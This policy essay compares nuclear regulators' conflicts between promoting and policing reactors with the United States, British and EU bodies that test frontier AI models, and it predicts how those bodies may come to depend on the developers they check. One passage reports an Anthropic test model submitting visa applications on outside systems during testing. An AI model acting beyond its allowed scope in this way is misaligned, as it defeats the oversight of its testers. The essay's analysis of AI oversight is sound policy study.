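| Construction time | Total cost at 5 percent interest | Total cost at 12 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
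| 6 years | $1.13 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 12 years | $1.33 billion | $2.01 billion |

Doubling the construction time at the low rate adds about $190 million, and applying the higher rate to a six-year project adds about $220 million. Doing both adds nearly $880 million, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. A regulator that orders changes during construction and a central bank that raises interest rates can each fairly blame the other for much of the increase.

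Studies of construction costs find that regulation raised them. Charles Komanoff, a critic of the industry, calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of new American reactors more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. He attributed most of the rise to stricter standards, which he thought were necessary because the number of reactors was growing. The AEC, which had a double mandate, did much of this tightening. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to plants that were half built, when changes are especially expensive.

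Later work attributes less of the cost increase to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in containment building costs, and workers in recent projects were far less productive than planners had assumed. Some of the extra supervision was a response to regulation, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

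*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that reactor construction costs rose much less in France than in the United States and fell in South Korea. France and South Korea each built similar plants repeatedly under one dominant utility, while dozens of American utilities ordered many designs. Both countries also had regulators closer to government than the NRC, so the comparison gives the over-caution argument some support. But South Korea discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of its savings may have come from weaker quality control.

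The strongest part of the argument concerns the power plants that run instead of reactors. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants over safety problems. *Impacts of Nuclear Plant Shutdown on Coal-Fired Power Generation and Infant Health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (Severnini, 2017) found that coal plants replaced almost all the lost electricity. Air pollution rose near the coal plants, and babies in the most affected areas were probably born smaller. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated that higher electricity prices in Japan after Fukushima led people to heat their homes less, and that this killed more people than the accident did.

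These harms are real, and a safety regulator will not see them in its own records. Their size depends on what replaces the reactor, since gas, wind or solar power does much less damage to health than an old coal plant. They also don't show that the NRC should weigh the need for electricity when it decides whether a reactor is safe. Congress could instead pay for more reviewers, support construction or tax coal pollution. The evidence that particular rules were badly timed or too expensive is stronger than the evidence that separation stopped the country from building reactors.

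### How strong the case for separation is

There is moderate evidence that giving one agency conflicting jobs makes it perform worse, especially if it has to help and restrain the same companies. There is much less evidence that separating those jobs prevents accidents. The best support for separation comes from documents that show how the conflict affected decisions, such as those on the AEC's control over safety research. Separation would have given someone else control of the research funding, as the 1974 Act partly did.

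Separation also leaves elected politicians with as much influence over the regulator as before. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, treat a regulator's relationship with its political overseers as a distinct part of its design, which they call vertical structure. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior*, a study of three American bank regulators between the 1960s and 2006, found that their attention to consumer protection varied with politics, financial crises and their own histories. It concluded that structure matters less than reformers often assume.

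Nobody has tested the other protections statistically, so the evidence for them comes from the same kind of cases. Publication has the clearest effect. When the AEC withheld its 1965 accident estimates and TEPCO held back its 15.7-metre tsunami figure, outsiders could not challenge either. Publishing the figures would have had little downside, though it would not have guaranteed a better decision.

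Outside review has a more mixed record. The ACRS identified the weaknesses in the Fermi reactor's safety case, Ibaraki prefecture produced a better tsunami estimate than the national regulator had required, and foreign governments grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was also an outside reviewer, but it let the power companies supply its reasoning. To be effective, outside reviewers seem to need their own information and people who can analyse it.

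Public hearings have the weakest support as a direct safeguard. The emergency cooling hearings led to somewhat stricter rules, but the AEC kept licensing plants in the meantime. Their main benefit was getting internal disagreements on the record. A regulator could do much of that more easily by publishing staff objections with its decisions.

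## AI oversight bodies that also serve national competitiveness

Since 2023, governments have set up several bodies to examine advanced AI, and most of them also have to help their country's AI industry. They have much less power than a nuclear regulator. The NRC can stop a reactor from starting by refusing it a licence, while none of the main AI bodies approves models before companies release them.

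The European Union's AI Office comes closest to being a regulator, because it can demand that a company change a model or take it off the market. The American and British testing centres examine models that companies choose to share, and the companies decide what to do about the results. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October 2026, only coordinates and recommends.

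| Body | Legal basis and parent | Stated aims | Power over a release | Money and staff | Who controls the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Executive decision. Part of the Commerce Department | Test for national security risks, support American innovation, resist foreign rules | None | Reportedly $10 million a year | Commerce secretary, increasingly the White House |
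| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and a charter. White House | Keep the American lead, protect Americans | None | Not published | President |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision. Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Study serious security risks, support growth | None | About £66 million a year in 2025 | The department, under the technology secretary |
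| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act. European Commission | Enforce rules on general-purpose models, promote AI | Can demand changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | More than 140 staff planned at launch | European Commission |

### How the US AI Safety Institute became CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate companies. Its job was to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks.

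On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute's standards had been voluntary, so they had not legally limited anyone. Much of the technical work continued under the new name. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also gained tasks more related to competition, such as looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and opposing what the administration considered excessive regulation by other governments.

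The administration's AI plan, published the next month, put competition in its title, *Winning the Race* (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Under the plan, CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate the most advanced American models for national security risks, and to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition of the technology. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name puts "innovation" before "standards", and the 2025 renaming had already removed "safety".

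CAISI has no statute of its own. NIST, its parent agency, does its AI work partly under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which House Science Committee (2026) staff describe as directing several agencies' work on AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. Until it does, a commerce secretary can change the centre's purpose by announcement, as Lutnick did, whereas the AEC's duties changed only when Congress passed a law.

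### What happens before an American company releases a model

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models" (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The requested access period is about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

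According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order aimed both to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, and to strengthen defences for public and private computer systems.

The centre had already examined unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). If its scientists find that a model gives dangerous help to an attacker, they can tell the company and the rest of the government, but the centre cannot require a fix or stop the model's release. The developer still has good reasons to fix the problem, including its reputation and its wish for government contracts.

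The Commerce Department has stronger powers over exports. Financial Express reports that in June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. Export controls can hurt a company badly, but they govern who abroad may use a technology and do not require anyone to judge whether it is safe for people at home.

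### Control of the testing centre

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lasted only days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. This could have been an ordinary precaution against a possible conflict of interest, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models, but the department had presumably seen his employment history before it hired him, and the administration was in conflict with Anthropic that year.

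Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman then became acting head. The Senate had confirmed him as director of NIST only that month, so he was running both the testing centre and its parent agency.

The White House has also become more involved in the centre's work. In October The Information reported that three senior officials would move from CAISI to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems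 with the Commerce Department.

The move could give the testers more influence, because the people who decide AI policy would hear their findings directly. It also makes it easier for those people to hold back findings they dislike. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of a news report, states that the centre has already stopped publishing its assessments. Critics quoted there fear that officials could alter or mute results to favour the industry. The summary attributes the halt to the lack of a permanent leader and the change in oversight, and cites no case of a suppressed finding.

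The centre is also poorly funded, with a reported $10 million a year, about a hundredth of the NRC's budget. It also works on systems that nobody yet knows how to test well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same summary, said that tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have usually checked only the final result, such as whether the agent booked a flight. Such tests can miss harmful things the agent did along the way.

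### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a conservative outlet's report that reproduces the main clauses, lists four layers of control in each company:

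- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

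The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test method. The companies are therefore to work out standards among themselves. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

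Officials agreed on some dates with the companies at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. By that date the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but they do not establish how good the audit has to be or whether the public will see it.

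The government may be able to enforce the accord indirectly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promised an external audit and then skipped it might face a case. This would not cover a company that completed its audit and released a dangerous model anyway, because it would have kept its promise. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* also left the FTC's chairman without secure protection from dismissal.

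### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October and gave it the task of coordinating the government's work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He added that it would protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes the post at length, and the quoted description of the task does not mention safety.

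Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. All four hold other full-time jobs and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The administration has not published a budget or staff list for the force.

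The force's charter covers safety in more detail than Trump's post. The force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. It must review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and suggest how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Because Congress has passed no broad law on AI, a force that looks only at existing powers is unlikely to recommend anything like a licence, though Clayton could still tell the president that he needs a new law. The charter also allows the administration to extend the force's work or hand it to another body, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

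Clayton applies strategic pressure himself. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September he had called AI a national security issue and rejected a pause in its development because other countries would continue. These are serious arguments, and an intelligence chief is well placed to judge what rivals are doing. But Clayton is now responsible for assessing the risks of rapid development after publicly arguing that slowing down would be a bad strategy.

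The force has still asked more of the companies than its founding post suggested. When it began work in mid-October, it told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has no clear power of its own to punish a laboratory that does not report them.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. FINRA is effective partly because the law requires most brokers to belong to it, whereas an AI company could leave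 a voluntary body if it disliked the rules.

The Justice Department, which has real enforcement powers, announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases and be the department's contact with Clayton's group. Its main targets are foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. Under its founding memorandum, it will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", so prosecutors now share the promotional aim.

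### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its founding policy paper, the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. Its job was to test advanced models, do research and share what it learned so that advances in AI would not take the government by surprise.

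Companies give it access voluntarily. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, looking at biology, cyberattacks and software development. The companies had already decided to release the models, and the institutes published their results as preliminary findings, not as a judgement that either model was fit for release.

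In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work would not change, which was largely true of its technical research. But the government's announcement presented the new focus as a way to "unleash growth". It also introduced a partnership between the government and Anthropic to find economic uses for AI, so Kyle's department was seeking to work with a company whose models its own institute tested.

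The institute has no duty to promote AI, so it does not have a double mandate. The conflict is in the department that funds it and employs its head. Ministers had promised to make the institute an independent statutory body, but it remains part of the department. Its budget is several times CAISI's reported budget, so it can afford to do more of its own testing. Companies have an incentive to cooperate with a team that finds real faults in their models, but the institute's influence still depends on their goodwill.

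### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, inside the department that runs its digital policy. The EU's AI Act then gave the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, and the Office does this work. The Commission could not use its full enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply.

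The Act's strictest rules cover models that pose what it calls systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but does not have to wait for approval.

If tests show that a new model gives major help to cyberattackers, the AI Office can first demand the developer's documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with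 a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

This is much closer to the NRC's power to shut down a running plant than to its power to refuse a licence. It may work less well for AI, because once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, copies remain in use even if the developer withdraws the original.

The AI Office is the clearest case of a double mandate among these bodies. Under Article 1, the AI Act's purpose is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In 2024 the Commission organised the Office with units for AI safety and compliance beside units for innovation and for research in AI and robotics. The Commission also wants more European AI companies, and in February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €200 billion of investment in AI.

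The treaties bar members of the Commission from taking instructions from national governments, which gives the Office some protection from a president or prime minister who wants a favour for a local company. The treaties do not protect the Office from the Commission's own industrial policy, and its director is a Commission official whom the Commission can move to another post. The wish to promote European AI may sometimes make the Office stricter, though, because most of the largest developers it supervises are American. A fine on an American company could then look like protectionism even if it was justified on safety grounds.

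### Private auditors in New York City

New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on private auditors and has no promotional aim. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it picks 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, the women's ratio is 0.75 (30 divided by 40).

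The auditor cannot have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in its maker. But the employer chooses the auditor and usually pays for the audit. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

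*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law leaves too much to employers, who largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. A double mandate cannot explain the low numbers, since the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has no AI industry to promote.

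The White House accord calls for a wider examination than New York does, and of far more powerful systems. But it leaves even more to the companies, since each hires its own auditor and no official is legally required to check that the audit took place.

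## What the nuclear record predicts for AI regulators

Most of the AI bodies cannot refuse a company anything, so the part of the nuclear record about pressure to grant licences does not apply to them. But the officials who test AI models, much like the AEC's reviewers, judge a technology that their government wants and get most of their evidence from the companies that make it.

### Reactors and AI models compared

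The closest counterpart to a power reactor is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems of its time.

| | Power reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before use | The NRC must approve construction and operation | Companies need no approval in the United States, Britain or the EU |
| Agreed safety measures | Legal dose limits, a limit on fuel temperature, estimated odds of core damage | Many tests, but no agreement on which results are safe |
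| Speed of change | One plant may run for 60 years | Companies replace models within months |
| Who knows the system | Mainly the applicant, though the NRC can demand data | Mainly the developer, which in the United States and Britain decides what testers see |
| Number of firms | More than 40 American utilities in 1998 | Six companies signed the White House accord |
| Military value | Weapons plants are separate from civilian plants | The same model can serve civilian and military users |

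Licensing an AI model only before release would cover less of the danger than a reactor licence does. A reactor cannot release radiation until its owner loads the fuel, but a model can act on outside computers while its developer is still testing it. Stan reports that the first case before the Super Intelligence Force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A regulator modelled on the NRC would therefore also need some authority over training and testing. President Trump's June 2026 order on pre-release testing does not authorise even a licence for release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

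Today's AI testers are more like the AEC than the NRC because they lack agreed measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says there is "no settled science" of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top score on a standard test, so it can no longer tell them apart, and a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. For regulators, 1971 is a closer match than the 1940s, the period people often compare with AI today, as the historian Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. In 1971, the AEC set limits for emergency cooling before anyone had tested it realistically.

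An AI developer would probably have replaced its model by the end of a review as long as Clinch River's 14 months, so AI companies have a stronger case against delay than utilities did. A former OpenAI safety lead still wants nuclear-style rules, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). But mistakes in AI rules should also show up sooner, and a regulator could learn from them much faster than the NRC can.

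The small number of frontier AI companies may make it easier for them to inspect one another. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. David Victor, a policy professor who sits on the institute's advisory board, proposes something similar for AI in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He argues that a program with only a few firms could cover most of the frontier market. But utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by sharing safety lessons. AI companies compete directly, and Victor expects them to guard their key employees and trade secrets.

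Military value is the hardest difference to deal with. In 1974 Congress put the weapons plants in one agency and civilian regulation in another, but it cannot divide a general-purpose model that way. Strategic pressure therefore acts more directly on the people who judge the model's safety.

### What other writers have drawn from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software, which is hard to detect or count, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on its risks as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if it provides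 no model to copy, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also notes some of these writers' warning that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check what a different policy would have done.

The most relevant works are those on domestic safety, several of which use the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below preset limits, as reactor companies do. Another would have private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, while a public body tests for the most serious dangers itself. Hatz calls this group of works "quite optimistic". In her summary, they deal mainly with how to design a regulator, which leaves open what happens when a president or legislature pressures one. Law and Ho come closer to that problem in their work on the IAEA, whose mission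 is both to promote and to control nuclear technology.

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the American record. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) praises the 1954 Atomic Energy Act for giving companies a single federal regulator and room to grow, and recommends the same for AI. Companies do benefit from one clear set of rules, but that regulator was the AEC, whose double mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power Congress ended 20 years later. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* takes the NRC as the model and blames the 2025 orders for weakening it. It describes the earlier NRC as shielded from political and industry influence, which is too generous given Senator Domenici's budget threat in 1998 and the Davis-Besse decision in 2001.

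The nuclear cases suggest six predictions about AI regulators. Each describes a tendency, and certain events would show it to be wrong.

### The wording of the safety duty changes first

An agency can reword its mission statement without a technical argument, and the change seldom provokes much opposition because the legal standard stays the same. But a reviewer who wants more time then has to explain how the delay serves the new mission. The NRC adopted its "enabling" mission statement 18 months before it proposed dropping ALARA.

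The sign to watch for is a body whose name, mission or performance goals gain words about growth or leadership while its tests and powers stay the same. This has already happened twice to the US testing centre, now called CAISSI. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why it no longer published its safety reports, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That order of events fits the prediction, but the turnover in the centre's leadership could explain the lack of published reports equally well.

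If Britain's renamed institute is still publishing unwelcome findings several years from now, the new name will have mattered little. The prediction would also be wrong if AI bodies usually lost money or powers but kept their safety missions.

### The regulator borrows the developer's staff and tests

A regulator that cannot match a developer's salaries or computing power will tend to start from the developer's own tests, and so look most closely at what the company has already checked. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission went further in 1992, when it asked the power companies to draft the commission's reasons for keeping a weak rule.

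To see whether this is happening in AI, an outsider needs to know who designed each test and who ran it. Early evidence suggests dependence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, and the people able to run good tests increasingly work for private firms. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those evaluators' access and ignore their findings.

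AI regulators borrow staff from companies less often than they borrow tests. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at the testing centre because he had worked for Anthropic, and Victor doubts that companies would lend their best engineers.

The better-funded British institute, which runs its own tests, is the best evidence against the prediction. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, so at least one developer does not seem to want a weak tester. The prediction would fail if government testers gained a legal right of access and regularly found serious faults that the companies' own tests had missed.

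### Deadlines narrow the questions

Testing an AI model takes calendar time as well as staff. Suppose testers run an AI agent on a simulated company network for ten days and then need five days to study what it did, so one round takes 15 days. If they find a fault and the company spends a week fixing it, a second round to check the repair would finish on day 37.

| Access period | What the testers can finish |
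|---|---|
| 14 days | No complete round |
| 30 days | One round, with no check that the repair worked |
| 90 days | Four rounds, with a week for repairs after each of the first three |

In the debate over the June order, the companies wanted a review period of 14 days instead of the draft's 90, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. The law-firm summary in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the final 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The 30 days run before the company gives the model to other "trusted partners", so some testing could continue while those partners use it. But the government cannot block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)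 points out, and a company need not wait for an unfinished test.

The order also limits the questions by subject, because agencies decide which models it covers by measuring their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking might fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements with companies.

No public record shows which tests the agencies have dropped for lack of time. A list of planned tests that marked the unfinished ones would show this. The prediction would be wrong if the testers completed their full range of tests within 30 days, or if companies routinely gave them more time on request.

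### A national-security route avoids the ordinary review

A department that can invoke national security may approve a technology under its own rules and keep its reasons secret. The DOE's weapons plants and private test reactors are the nuclear examples.

American AI companies have no compulsory review to avoid, so the sign to watch for is testing moving from civilian bodies to security agencies. The June order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency to design the testing framework. They have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST is not in charge. The NSA uses a classified test to set the threshold for coverage. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. European law already provides a way out of civilian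 review, because the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating AI safety as a matter for security officials favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Security officials have also gained a role in nuclear regulation. The 2025 orders directed the NRC to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits, and both departments want more reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies' claims of urgent energy needs have also put pressure on regulators to reconsider ALARA.

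In the nuclear cases, strategic pressure nearly always favoured speed, but with AI, security concerns have also led to scrutiny. The June order followed official alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, reportedly called the president to argue against the order. A dangerous AI model could threaten a country's own banks and hospitals within days, so its security officials have a reason for caution that their nuclear predecessors seldom had. This prediction would look much weaker if security officials stopped a release that economic officials wanted, or if civilian testers published findings on models that the military uses.

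### Separation leaves budgets and appointments open

A legislature can create a separate regulator with one law, but politicians still vote on its budget and choose its leaders. Signs of political pressure would be long vacancies, dismissals without a stated reason, and budget cuts soon after an unpopular decision.

None of the main AI bodies is independent by statute, so nobody can test this prediction on them yet. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes that Congress create a commission of about five members with power to investigate, make rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders. He thinks the commission should in principle be independent, but that the Supreme Court's recent decisions probably prevent this. He suggests instead that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause. No court could enforce that promise, and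 even a statute did not protect Christopher Hanson from dismissal at the NRC.

Another proposal would avoid annual budget fights but expose the regulator to pressure from the companies that fund it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body modelled on FINRA, which the brokerage industry pays for. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

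Control of enforcement also matters. Under the memorandum that created the Justice Department's AI task force, department offices should, on request, notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or seek charges, according to Bracewell. This could make cases more consistent, but it also gives early notice of them to a group whose tasks include promoting innovation.

Political control could also make a regulator too harsh on a company the president dislikes. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the administration could also use the June order's trusted-partner provision against companies it is in conflict with. The nuclear cases are little help in predicting this, because presidents who wanted more reactors seldom had a reason to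 punish the companies building them.

An AI commission that ruled against a president's wishes and kept its members and budget would count strongly against this prediction.

### Reform follows an accident and then wears away

After an accident, voters and legislators are willing to pay for safety. Later, they still see the cost of the rules in every budget, but they can't see the accidents the rules prevent. Three Mile Island led to stricter rules and, according to *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), a separate enforcement office. Nilsen also reports that an internal NRC document proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 percent, though the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. An NRC employee told her that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed.

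If AI regulation follows the nuclear pattern, binding rules will come soon after a serious accident, and exemptions and fewer inspections will follow some years later. The incidents of 2026 led to a voluntary accord and a task force. Stan writes that at its first formal meeting in October, the task force commissioned a report on risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. Victor thinks no AI incident so far is serious enough to bring about even strong self-regulation. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a disaster, which is evidence against the first half of the prediction.

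Some researchers think this pattern is far more dangerous for AI than for reactors, because people who lost control of a very powerful system would not get a second chance to write better rules. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) raises this contrast with nuclear power and replies that most AI failures so far have been visible and gradual, like the near misses that nuclear regulators learned from. Near misses help only if someone acts on them, as the NRC failed to do after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. Emil Michael, who is building the force's reporting system, will need people who can analyse reports as well as companies willing to send them.

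### How well the nuclear cases support these predictions

| Prediction | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changes first | The NRC's mission statement of 2025 and the rules that followed | One case, and Congress had threatened the agency's budget long before |
| Borrowed staff and tests | The AEC on emergency cooling, Japan's regulators on blackouts and tsunamis, the NRC at Davis-Besse | Ibaraki prefecture made its own tsunami estimate, so dependence is not inevitable |
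| Deadlines narrow questions | The Fermi reactor permit, the NRC since 2025 | Nobody has yet identified the questions that NRC staff dropped |
| National-security route | American weapons plants, the Army's SL-1 reactor, the DOE's test reactors | All from one country |
| Budgets and appointments stay open | The NRC in 1998 and since 2025 | Mainly one agency |
| Accident, reform, decline | Three Mile Island and Fukushima | Congress split up the AEC without an accident |

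Of the six predictions, the one that regulators will depend on the developer has by far the best support. This dependence appeared in both the United States and Japan, before and after lawmakers separated regulation from promotion, and again at the FAA with the 737 MAX. The funding history of the offshore oil regulator gives some support to the prediction about budgets. The prediction about wording is the weakest and may describe only the politics of the 2020s. All six share the selection problem of the AEC and NISA cases, so they probably make these pressures look harder to resist than they are.

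### Remedies with nuclear precedents

The most familiar remedy is to move the testers out of the department that promotes the technology, as Japan did with the NRA. A neutral department is harder to find for AI, because almost every department wants to use it. Separating testers from promoters also separates them from expertise, as AEC officials argued in the 1950s. The testers' source of funding may matter as much as which department they belong to. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that companies fund shared testing equipment, but not the writing of the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Congress did something similar in 1974 when it gave the NRC its own research office.

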